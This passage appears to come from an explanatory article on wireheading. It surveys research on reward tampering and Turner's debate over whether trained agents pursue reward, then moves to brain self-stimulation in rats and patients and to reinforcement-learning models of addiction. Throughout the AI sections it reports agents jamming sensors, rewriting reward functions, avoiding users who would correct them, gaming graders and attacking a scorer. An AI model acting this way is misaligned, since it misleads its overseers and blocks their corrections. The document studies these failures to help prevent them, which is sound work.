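Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be little help to someone who wants a clean floor, because it would clean only if cleaning taught it something.

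### Utility that depends on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a solution that would suit agents with ordinary tasks. An agent whose utility depends on its observations has reason to change them, but people often judge their situation by what they believe about the world. Hibbard couldn't see his dogs while he was writing, yet he believed that they were resting in the kitchen and was satisfied that they were reasonably happy. A film on television would change what he saw without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

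He proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first uses its past actions and observations to learn a model of the world, and then calculates utility from the state of things in that model. Since some facts are hidden, it averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible sequence of hidden events in the model. Suppose the robot has pushed the dirt behind the sofa, and its model gives a 95% chance that the dirt is still there. A step with a clean camera image is then worth 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points instead of 1.

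The history has to include actions because a spotless image is evidence of a clean floor if the robot has just mopped, but not if it has taped a picture over the lens. A robot like this might experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works, but would have no reason to deceive itself with one. Its model would include the box, and fake images would make it harder to keep track of the real dirt.

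Omohundro's chess machine rejected a fake score for much the same reason, but he assumed that it represented winning correctly. Hibbard wanted agents to learn their own models, which means their designers cannot know beforehand how those models will represent anything. The designers would therefore supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and the agent would look for a match in its model. If it found none, it would fail or keep searching. A loose description might match the wrong thing, such as a mannequin.

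Hibbard used two worked examples to show that such agents need not delude themselves, but acknowledged that this was not a proof for any broad class of agents. He did prove, under some common assumptions, that his agents would not choose to modify their utility functions.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, applied the same reasoning to himself. He predicted from his model of the world that becoming addicted to methamphetamine would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his relationship with his wife. He still valued both, so he did not take the drug. He accepted that this approach requires an accurate model, but argued that agents with inaccurate ones would fail in much simpler ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

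This is less reassuring when the error works in the agent's favour, as it did for the robot whose simulator made dirt behind the sofa disappear.

### Observed reward or the state of the world

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set the two kinds of agent side by side. In the simple case of an agent that takes one action a, the value of that action is:

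- for a reinforcement-learning agent, V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r
- for a utility agent, V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability the agent assigns to state s after action a, and B(r | s) is the probability it assigns to observing reward r in that state. The reinforcement-learning agent adds up the rewards it expects to observe, whereas the utility agent's formula does not include observed reward. If each of the cleaning robot's plans counts as one action, the reinforcement-learning agent values cleaning at 6, pushing at 8 and covering at 9. A utility agent with the owner's preferences values them at 6, 0 and 0.

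The utility agent's formula does not guarantee safety, because a state of the world includes the state of the sensor. Everitt and Hutter construct a utility function that values each state at whatever the sensor would report there. An agent with this function is a utility agent, but it would still jam its sensor. To prevent this, the utility function must ignore whatever the agent has done to its sensors.

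Another difficulty is writing the utility function. It has to refer to the agent's internal representation of the world, which may be unreadable if the agent is a neural network. Reward is much easier to provide, because people only need to judge how satisfied they are.

### Learning the goal without faking the evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning tries to combine these advantages. The agent is supposed to maximise an unknown utility function, and it treats reward as evidence about what that function is. It gives each candidate function u an initial probability C(u) and revises these probabilities when it observes rewards.

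An agent like this may still fake the evidence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program can either reach a neutral position or lose, and considers two utility functions:

| Candidate | Probability | Value of the neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the program loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to report 1. Only candidate B gives 1 for losing, so the program becomes certain that B is correct. Under B, losing is worth 1, so the program prefers losing with a rigged sensor to the neutral position, which is worth 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent values actions exactly as a reinforcement-learning agent does.

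They therefore restrict the agent's actions by comparing two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the correct reward for that state, according to the candidate functions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state to which the action might lead, the predictions agree for every possible reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

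If the chess program rigs its sensor, it will certainly observe a reward of 1 after losing. But according to its candidates, the chance that 1 is the correct reward for losing is only 1/3, so the restriction rules this action out. If the program leaves the sensor alone, the predictions agree, and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

The restriction prevents the agent from choosing actions in order to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction. It can still learn from what it observes. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not affect someone's belief that there is milk, but seeing milk there should. Holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes while looking would be self-deception.

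They prove that, for permitted actions, observed reward drops out of the calculation. The agent values each state according to its current beliefs about the true utility function. Its designers do not have to list every action that counts as tampering.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a sensor condition that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor accurate.

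The proof applies to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the agent's two sets of predictions to agree whenever the sensor works properly, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to ensure this reliably. The restriction removes the incentive to tamper but does not make tampering impossible. For example, the chess program may jam its sensor at 0 in the neutral position, because both candidates give a reward of 0 there.

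### Judging plans by the present reward function

Another approach has the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues trace this approach to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent predicts what would happen under each plan and scores the result. It then gains nothing by rewriting the function to give the maximum reward for everything, because the current function still gives a dirty floor 0.

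Let θ_t be the reward function at step t. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards R(s_t; θ_t). If an agent instead judges its plans by its current reward function, then at step k it tries to maximise the sum of R(s_t; θ_k).

Everitt and colleagues compare such agents in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the agent comes past, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

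- An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, and realises that a new one would change its later behaviour, leaves the tiles alone. But it also avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, and plans as if its later behaviour would follow that function anyway, neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. It gathers diamonds, as the user intended.

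Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering, because it prevents a correction the user meant to make. Judging plans by the present reward function removes an agent's incentive to invent an easier goal, but it can also give the agent a reason to protect a wrong one. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function avoids this problem, but its planning also doesn't protect the function from accidental changes.

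These results depend on assumptions about how the reward function affects the world. For instance, if other people or machines can read an agent's reward function, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward function, as in value reinforcement learning. Under similar assumptions, these agents have no incentive to make the feedback misleading. They do have an incentive to make it more informative, which they may do in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

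Any of these agents may be vulnerable to false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if it had taped pictures to its camera lens. If the reward function counts the diamonds in the image, the present function rewards the fake ones as much as any later function would. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

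One remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world. Majha and colleagues objected that this gives the agent a reason to tamper with its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues responded that the agent can also judge its plans by its present way of forming beliefs. If it does this and ignores the effects of future changes to how it forms beliefs, it has no incentive to corrupt that process. The reward function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done its task.

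Even combined, these methods do not prevent gaming. Armstrong's weather AI can still raise the air pressure with carbon dioxide, which does not require it to change its reward function, falsify its barometers or deceive itself.

### Can an agent tell reward from what it stands for?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the problem begins when an agent has to learn its goal. Suppose people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with something in the world, and leave it to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because people send a reward every time the agent does something they like. An agent that accepts this explanation has an incentive to intervene in how it receives its reward.

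An agent might investigate the possibility even if it thinks the possibility is unlikely. Suppose the cleaning robot expects to work for 100 days. It thinks there is a 95% chance that its points depend on the floor and a 5% chance that they depend on the camera image. If they depend on the floor, it loses 6 points by covering the camera for one day. If they depend on the image, it discovers a trick that earns an extra 3 points a day, or 300 in total. The expected loss is 5.7 points and the expected gain is 15, so the experiment is worthwhile.

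For an agent to take control of its reward in this way, several things have to be true:

1. It learns its goal from signals such as reward.
2. It gives enough weight to the possibility that the signal itself is the goal.
3. It plans far enough ahead to benefit from experiments and from taking control.
4. It can gain control of how its reward reaches it.
5. It chooses its actions because it expects them to achieve the goal it has inferred.

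Each condition can fail. Hibbard's agents have their goal described in advance by their designers, so they do not learn it from reward. A designer might also give an agent a strong initial bias against treating the signal as the goal, though Everitt and Hutter's open question shows how hard it is to specify suitable beliefs. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep a sufficiently capable agent out indefinitely.

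Cohen and colleagues discuss approaches that would weaken other conditions, but have concerns about all of them. Myopia limits how far ahead an agent plans. Imitation learning trains it to copy people instead of maximising reward. Quantilization makes it choose randomly among fairly good actions instead of looking for the best, and risk aversion makes it avoid uncertain gambles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from people's behaviour, but Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent might also falsify its observations of that behaviour.

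The last condition has caused the most argument. An agent may receive reward throughout training without ever choosing an action in order to obtain it.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, makes the best-known case against expecting trained agents to pursue reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. Such an agent would, for example, prefer the reward for eating pizza to the pizza itself.

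During training, reward comes after the agent has acted and reinforces what it has just done. Turner suggests saying "cognition-updater" instead of "reward", because "reward" makes people think of something pleasant that the agent must want.

Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the processes active at the time, which are probably about rubbish, such as where a can is and how to grasp it. If the robot later becomes intelligent enough to understand the button, its training has given it no reason to press it. It can also foresee that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, until it no longer put rubbish away. That would be bad by its present goals, so it would leave the button alone. Hibbard avoided methamphetamine for the same reason, and Turner thinks this is why people usually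 do not wirehead.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who make it their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

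Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, but only with far more exploration than a real agent could manage. The guarantees therefore don't settle which real agents would seek reward this way. Turner writes that if human learning met the same conditions, people would travel across the world to take cocaine because the reward was so large. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The need for exploration also weakens the prediction that agents will find the delusion box, since Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have explored enough to be confident that it exists.

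Turner's argument does not rule out the robot learning to press the button by accident. If the robot bumps into the button early in training, the resulting reward makes it more likely to do so again. He advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

Training can turn such an accident into a habit. Suppose a robot covers its camera in 1% of its attempts and cleans in the other 99%. Each round of training multiplies the share of each behaviour by the points it earns, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Covering earns 9 points and cleaning earns 6, so the odds of covering increase by half each round. After 12 rounds the robot covers its camera in more than half its attempts, and after 20 in about 97%. The robot doesn't need any idea of what reward is for this to happen, but this training could not have taught it to cover its camera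 if it had never done so.

### Replies to Turner

Turner's argument applies best to "model-free policy gradient" training, which he identified as the essay's subject in a note added in 2023. This training directly adjusts an agent's tendencies to act and does not have it search for actions with a high predicted reward. He had already accepted that AIXI would pursue reward, because it is defined to do so, but doubted that real training would produce anything like AIXI. He expected similar conclusions for many agents that plan with a model, and thought the key factor was probably how much of an agent's computation consists of searching while it runs.

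Critics think the exceptions are more important. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question from 2024, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Turner's account and Ring and Orseau's can therefore both be right about the agents they describe, but they don't settle which of these agents future systems will resemble.

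A reader's review on the forum copy of *Reward is not the optimization target* agrees with Turner that reward maximisation does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning and needs a separate argument. But the reviewer has some sympathy for critics who think that Turner goes too far and that there are good reasons to take the possibility of reward maximisation seriously.

People are another difficult case for Turner, because their brains also learn from reward. He acknowledges that some people value reward strongly, and that most would probably rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. He thinks intelligent agents will often care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive.

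The most important change since 2022 concerns language models, which have already read about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons that a certain answer will earn a high reward, and it does, training can strengthen that way of reasoning as well as the answer. Turner had asked why a robot that put rubbish away in a blue room should come to care about reward any more than about blue walls. He argued that an agent would not think about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen such thoughts, but he has since withdrawn that argument.

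### Evidence from trained models

In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), Turner argued that models that cheat on programming tests are almost always finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into the program, and need not care about the reward signal itself. He also cited the 2024 tampering experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which, by his count, the model changed its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

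This suggests that tampering did not become the model's usual strategy. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, because a model that pursued reward might still fail to notice the opportunity, or might have learned elsewhere not to edit such files.

A commenter on the forum version of Turner's post offered a counterexample in which an AI had to minimise the time it took to compute a function and overwrote the timer so that it returned 0. This is tampering, but it does not show that the AI was pursuing reward, since it may just have treated lowering the timer's reading as its task.

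A model's written reasoning is ambiguous too. Turner notes that a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs reason. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

The 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues provide better evidence. Changing what a late version of OpenAI's o3 believed about the grader greatly changed how often it broke a promise to finish its task. A fixed habit of finishing tasks could not explain this, so the model must have used information about what the grader rewarded. An earlier version, with less reinforcement learning, used that information much less. This fits the prediction that training can strengthen reasoning about reward in models that already understand the concept.

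The behaviour of the o3 versions does not yet contradict Turner's forecast. In 2025, he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied situations, without instructions or training examples that taught it to do so. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigned the reward. The o3 versions acted in line with the grader's supposed preferences, which is not the same as interfering with its signal.

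The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get at their scorer, came closer to interference. But one incident cannot show how reliably a model would choose reward over its task, or whether it valued the score for its own sake.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on many descriptions of AIs that pursue reward and might imitate them. He therefore proposed a stricter test, which is met only if the behaviour also appears in a model that was never trained on text about AI, or if there is other good evidence that reinforcement learning alone caused it.

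### What changes if the agent plans

If someone takes down the curtain, the robot that found it by accident may keep backing into the same corner until training changes its habit, whereas a robot that planned to cover its camera will look for another cover, such as a towel. The planning robot may also have reason to guard the covered camera, avoid the person who would uncover it, or take control of whatever sends its reward. Ring and Orseau's prediction about survival and Cohen and colleagues' prediction about intervention both require this kind of planning. Neither prediction applies to the boat in CoastRunners, which could collect points in its lagoon without protecting anything.

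The broad definition covers both the boat and the planner. Even if Turner is right that trained agents will rarely pursue reward for its own sake, designers should expect agents to learn shortcuts that happen to earn it. But even many examples of such shortcuts are not evidence that agents will try to seize control of their reward.

A habit can still become general enough to resemble a plan. A model trained on thousands of different tasks may learn to find out how each one is scored and do whatever scores well. It could then exploit a test that wasn't in its training, whether or not it wanted the reward.

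## What happens when animals and people can trigger their own reward?

Animals and people who can stimulate their own brains often do so repeatedly, sometimes neglecting food, sleep or family. How much they do this depends on where the electrode is and what else they could be doing. Many discovered the reward by accident.

### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1953, James Olds, a newcomer to brain surgery at McGill University in Montreal, tried to place an electrode in a rat's midbrain and missed. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), the electrode ended up much further forward. Olds let the rat wander around a table top and switched on the current whenever it was in a particular corner. The rat kept returning to that corner, and when he switched on the current somewhere else, it came to prefer the new place. The rat died before he had finished testing it, and he could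 not recover its brain to see exactly where the electrode had been.

His colleague Peter Milner then built a box in which rats could switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of school revision notes, describes 15 male rats with electrodes in various parts of the brain. Each day, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The half-hour was a control, because a rat that pressed out of curiosity or restlessness would have kept pressing without the current.

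Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat responded at least once:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
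| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate body | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

The result was clearest in the septal area, near the middle of the brain. The two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate body pressed only when the current was off, which suggests the current was unpleasant. Most sites had only one or two rats, and one press in a half-minute counted as much as fifty, so the table shows little about how hard the rats worked.

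*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) provided better measurements. The box had a pedal under its only opening, so rats that looked out stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, even without current. After that, they pressed it about five times an hour or less. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and at the best brain sites they reached 7,000. The current stopped after half a second, so they had to step off the pedal and press again to get more.

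In an early experiment with 76 electrodes spread around the brain, rats worked for stimulation at 36 points and avoided it at 11.

To test whether the small box had merely produced a compulsion to press, Olds had hungry rats run a maze for either food or stimulation. By the end of the test, the rats that ran for stimulation were as fast as those that ran for food. The stimulation group's first run each day came before they had received any current that day, yet their average time on it fell from more than 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth, so they must have remembered what was at the end of the maze. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats endured much more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating endured for food.

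Some rats eventually became sated with the stimulation and others did not. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and other drives, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours. It then slept, woke up and carried on at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times whether it had an hour or a whole day. The insatiable rat of popular accounts therefore had its electrode in the hypothalamus, unlike the septal rats that made Olds and Milner famous.

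### Did the rats starve themselves to death?

Many writers repeat the claim that rats pressed a lever for reward until they died. Jessica Taylor's student essay *Wireheading: Towards a Consumer Market?* (2012) describes rats that press the lever until they starve. Pearce's *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026) describes an "Olds rat" that presses 7,000 times an hour until it dies of self-neglect.

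Olds and Milner's rats did not starve. According to SimpleStudy, they ate normally outside the box, and all 15 died because the researchers killed them to examine their brains. The figure of 7,000 presses an hour comes from Olds's later work, where it was the highest rate at one site. Olds tested some of his rats for an hour a day for months, and the one that pressed for 26 hours stopped to sleep.

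The story does have a basis in experiments on hungry rats, though. In a 1956 article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds described a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours. On the way to its food, it stopped where it received brain stimulation and never went on to eat. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how often hungry rats pressed a lever for food when they could also get brain stimulation. In experiments where both were available only for the same limited time each day, rats gave up food to the point of starvation.

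The time limit is crucial because a rat that can eat for only one hour a day loses a whole day's food if it spends that hour on stimulation. If food were always available, the rat would miss little food by spending an hour this way. These experiments show that rats can choose stimulation over food even when their lives depend on eating, but not that a rat with a lever and constant access to food will starve.

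Experiments with drugs come closer to the popular story. Rats with unlimited access to intravenous stimulants such as cocaine have taken them until they lost a lot of weight and died. But stimulants also suppress appetite and are toxic, so neglect may not have been the only cause.

### Heath's patients

From 1950 to 1952, the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into the brains of 26 severely ill patients at Tulane University in New Orleans. Taylor, who relies on a 1986 book, recounts that a depressed woman told Heath he must be hitting "some goody place" when he stimulated her septal area. A depressed man who could control his own current triggered it 1,500 times an hour, until the researchers took the device away. Heath thought people stimulated themselves like this only when they were depressed.

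Taylor infers that people who are not depressed would not stimulate themselves compulsively. These patients are weak evidence for that, because all of them had severe mental illnesses.

Heath described two more patients in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963). Both could choose between buttons connected to different parts of their brains. One, a man with narcolepsy, preferred a button for the septal area, which made him alert and gave him a feeling of building up to an orgasm. He pressed it repeatedly because the orgasm never came. The other, who had epilepsy, pressed one button most often although others felt better. He said that it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing because he could not quite recall it. His account suggests frustration, so the number of presses probably does not show which sensation he liked best.

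Heath's best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of repeated hospital admissions for suicidal depression. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and when the researchers took the device away, he pleaded to use it a few more times. Heath then tested whether pleasurable stimulation would get him to have sex with a woman, and arranged for a prostitute to visit him.

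Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) calls this one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of "gay conversion therapy". Heath had implanted the electrodes for other reasons, but used them to try to change his patient's sexuality, as if it were an illness. B-19 had consented, but a suicidal man who depends on his psychiatrist may find it hard to refuse. That dependence also weakens the evidence, because a patient might exaggerate his pleasure to satisfy the doctor who controls the current. Later ethicists have called early experiments of this sort dubious even by the standards of their time.

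Other early reports do little to fill the gap. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a 1965 review, mentions "extreme euphoria" in some patients and a wish to marry the investigator in several others, but notes that few patients had described their feelings at length.

### A patient who could not stop

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage that Mind Hacks quotes, she increased the pleasure by running the device continuously at 75% of its maximum strength and adding short bursts at full strength. The bursts did not lead to orgasm.

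At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but always demanded it back soon afterwards. Over two years, the compulsion became associated with anxiety attacks, a feeling of detachment from herself, bouts of drinking too much fluid, and almost complete inactivity.

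Portenoy and colleagues also found that the current weakened the left side of her body and reduced sensation there. While it was on, her verbal abilities got worse and her visual and spatial abilities improved. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. One case can show that this is possible, but not how common it is. According to Taylor, the patient also had a history of addiction, so she may have been unusually vulnerable.

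A 2005 case report described a milder version in a man with Parkinson's disease. He found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a morphine-like feeling, and he grew fond of it.

### Wanting without liking

Norgren recalls that when Olds made his discovery, psychologists used "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms and took reward to mean pleasure. If a rat worked for the current, they assumed it enjoyed it. *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (Rolls, Burton and Mora, 1980) defines reward more cautiously, as something an animal will work for. This definition leaves open whether the animal feels anything pleasant.

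The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting" from "liking". "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue associated with it, has on behaviour, and "liking" is the pleasure of getting the reward. They put both words in quotation marks because they mean brain processes, which may differ from what a person consciously wants or likes. In their account, "wanting" depends heavily on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, while "liking" depends more on other systems, including the brain's natural opioids.

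Researchers can judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face, because rats, much like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1998, Berridge and Robinson reported that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains would no longer feed themselves, but still licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. The rats seemed to like the sugar without wanting it.

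Electrodes can produce the reverse. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by stimulating the hypothalamus, but the rats showed no more signs of liking the taste and, if anything, more signs of disliking it. The stimulated sites are closely related to the ones in Olds's experiments. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that every animal whose electrode triggered eating also stimulated itself at a high rate.

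A rat may therefore press thousands of times an hour without much pleasure. If so, the rats did not feel the bliss of science fiction's wireheads. The human cases partly fit this idea, since the man who chased a memory and the woman who begged for limits on her stimulator were not continuously blissful. But Portenoy's patient and B-19 both described pleasure, so "wanting" alone does not explain everything they said.

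Pearce goes further and calls the rat "urgently miserable", but the experiments do not support that either. Lip-licking measures a rat's response to sugar, not what the current feels like, and a rat that returns to the lever after sleeping may or may not be enjoying itself. Pearce also has a reason to prefer this interpretation, because he advocates changing human genes to raise people's normal level of happiness and wants to show that the rat is no argument against his proposal.

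Some older evidence suggests that self-stimulation is pleasurable. Norgren mentions that Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of cats and produced purring at only three. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found that rats stimulated themselves most readily. But cats also purr when they are in pain, so purring is not a reliable sign of pleasure.

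Dopamine and pleasure may also be less clearly separate in people. In 2019, Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks some of its effects, or a placebo before they listened to music. The first drug increased the pleasure they reported and the second reduced it. This makes it harder to claim that dopamine has nothing to do with enjoyment, but it does not refute the distinction, because music is a more complicated pleasure than sugar and the drugs may have acted indirectly.

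### Addictive drugs

Robinson and Berridge apply the distinction to addiction. They argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system of vulnerable people more sensitive to drugs and the cues associated with them, so that these people "want" the drugs more even if they like them no more than before, or less. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025) reviews three decades of research and defends this theory against rivals that put more weight on habit, withdrawal or loss of self-control.

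In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mathematical model of addiction as a fault in learning. It starts from a common method in reinforcement learning, in which the agent predicts how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects its predictions as it goes along. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, summarise the method in two steps. The agent first calculates its prediction error, δ:

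δ = γ × [R + V(next)] − V(now)

R is the reward it has just received, V(now) is the value it had given to its previous situation, and V(next) is the value it gives to the new one. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent then corrects its old estimate by a fraction ν of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + ν × δ

Once the prediction is right, δ is 0 and the value stops changing. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries a signal like δ in the brain. Cocaine and many other addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so Redish added a term D for the drug's effect. For a delay of one step, his version is:

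δ = max{γ × [R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

The "max" means that δ takes the larger of the two values, so after a dose it cannot fall below D, however high the agent's expectations already are. Each dose therefore produces a learning signal that the outcome was better than expected.

Suppose food is worth 10 points, γ is 1, ν is 0.5, and nothing of value comes afterwards. The drug is also worth 10 points but has a D of 2. For comparison, the middle column shows a better meal worth 12 points.

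| Times tried | Value of food worth 10 | Value of food worth 12 | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 11.25 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 11.6 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 27.5 |

The drug and the better meal have the same value to the agent for the first three rounds. On the fourth, the drug's error would ordinarily be 10 − 10.5 + 2 = 1.5, but the formula raises it to 2. From then on, every dose adds 1 point to the drug's value. After 13 doses, the agent values the drug more than a meal worth 20, and that value keeps rising without limit as the doses continue.

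Redish's model explains how someone might come to value a drug far above anything it provides. Tests of its predictions have had mixed results. A rat that already knows a tone means food usually learns little about a light that later appears with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. In the model, cocaine is always a surprise, so the rat should still learn about the light when the reward is cocaine. But in 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that rats learned less about the light with cocaine, much as they do with food.

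The same year, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% preferred the sweet water. Under Redish's model, cocaine should overtake any ordinary reward after enough doses. The model may describe part of what happens in some addicted individuals, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

### A snake with a drug problem

Behzadan and colleagues built on Redish's work in an experiment with the video game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, and the snake grows when it eats seeds. The game ends if the snake runs into a wall or itself, so a longer snake is harder to steer. The researchers added a "drug" fruit that earned more points than a seed but also made the snake grow more.

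A learning program played on an 8 × 8 grid under three conditions:

| Condition | Points per seed | Growth per seed | Points per drug | Growth per drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak drug | 20 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Strong drug | 20 | 1 | 120 | 8 |

Programs trained with either active drug ate slightly more drugs than seeds and earned less in total than programs for which the drug did nothing. Behzadan and colleagues interpreted this as addiction, which they defined as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of long-term reward.

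The experiment is an interesting early illustration, but it does not really test Redish's model because it lacks the D that experience cannot cancel. Its drug is just a larger ordinary reward, like the better meal in the table, and the programs can learn its correct value. They had also not settled on their best strategy when training stopped, so they may have needed more practice.

The strong drug also fails to meet one of the paper's conditions for guaranteeing addiction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a snake that starts with a length of 4, a drug would have to earn more than 55 times as much as a seed, because 1 + 0.9 × (64 − 4) = 55, but the strong drug earned 6 times as much. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so addiction could still occur, but the formula did not predict it here.

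It is also doubtful that the snake was wireheading. Points from the drug counted towards the total the snake was supposed to maximise, and it ended up with a lower total. This looks more like incompetence than misalignment, by the inequality Everitt and Hutter used to separate the two.

### How far the parallel with reinforcement learning goes

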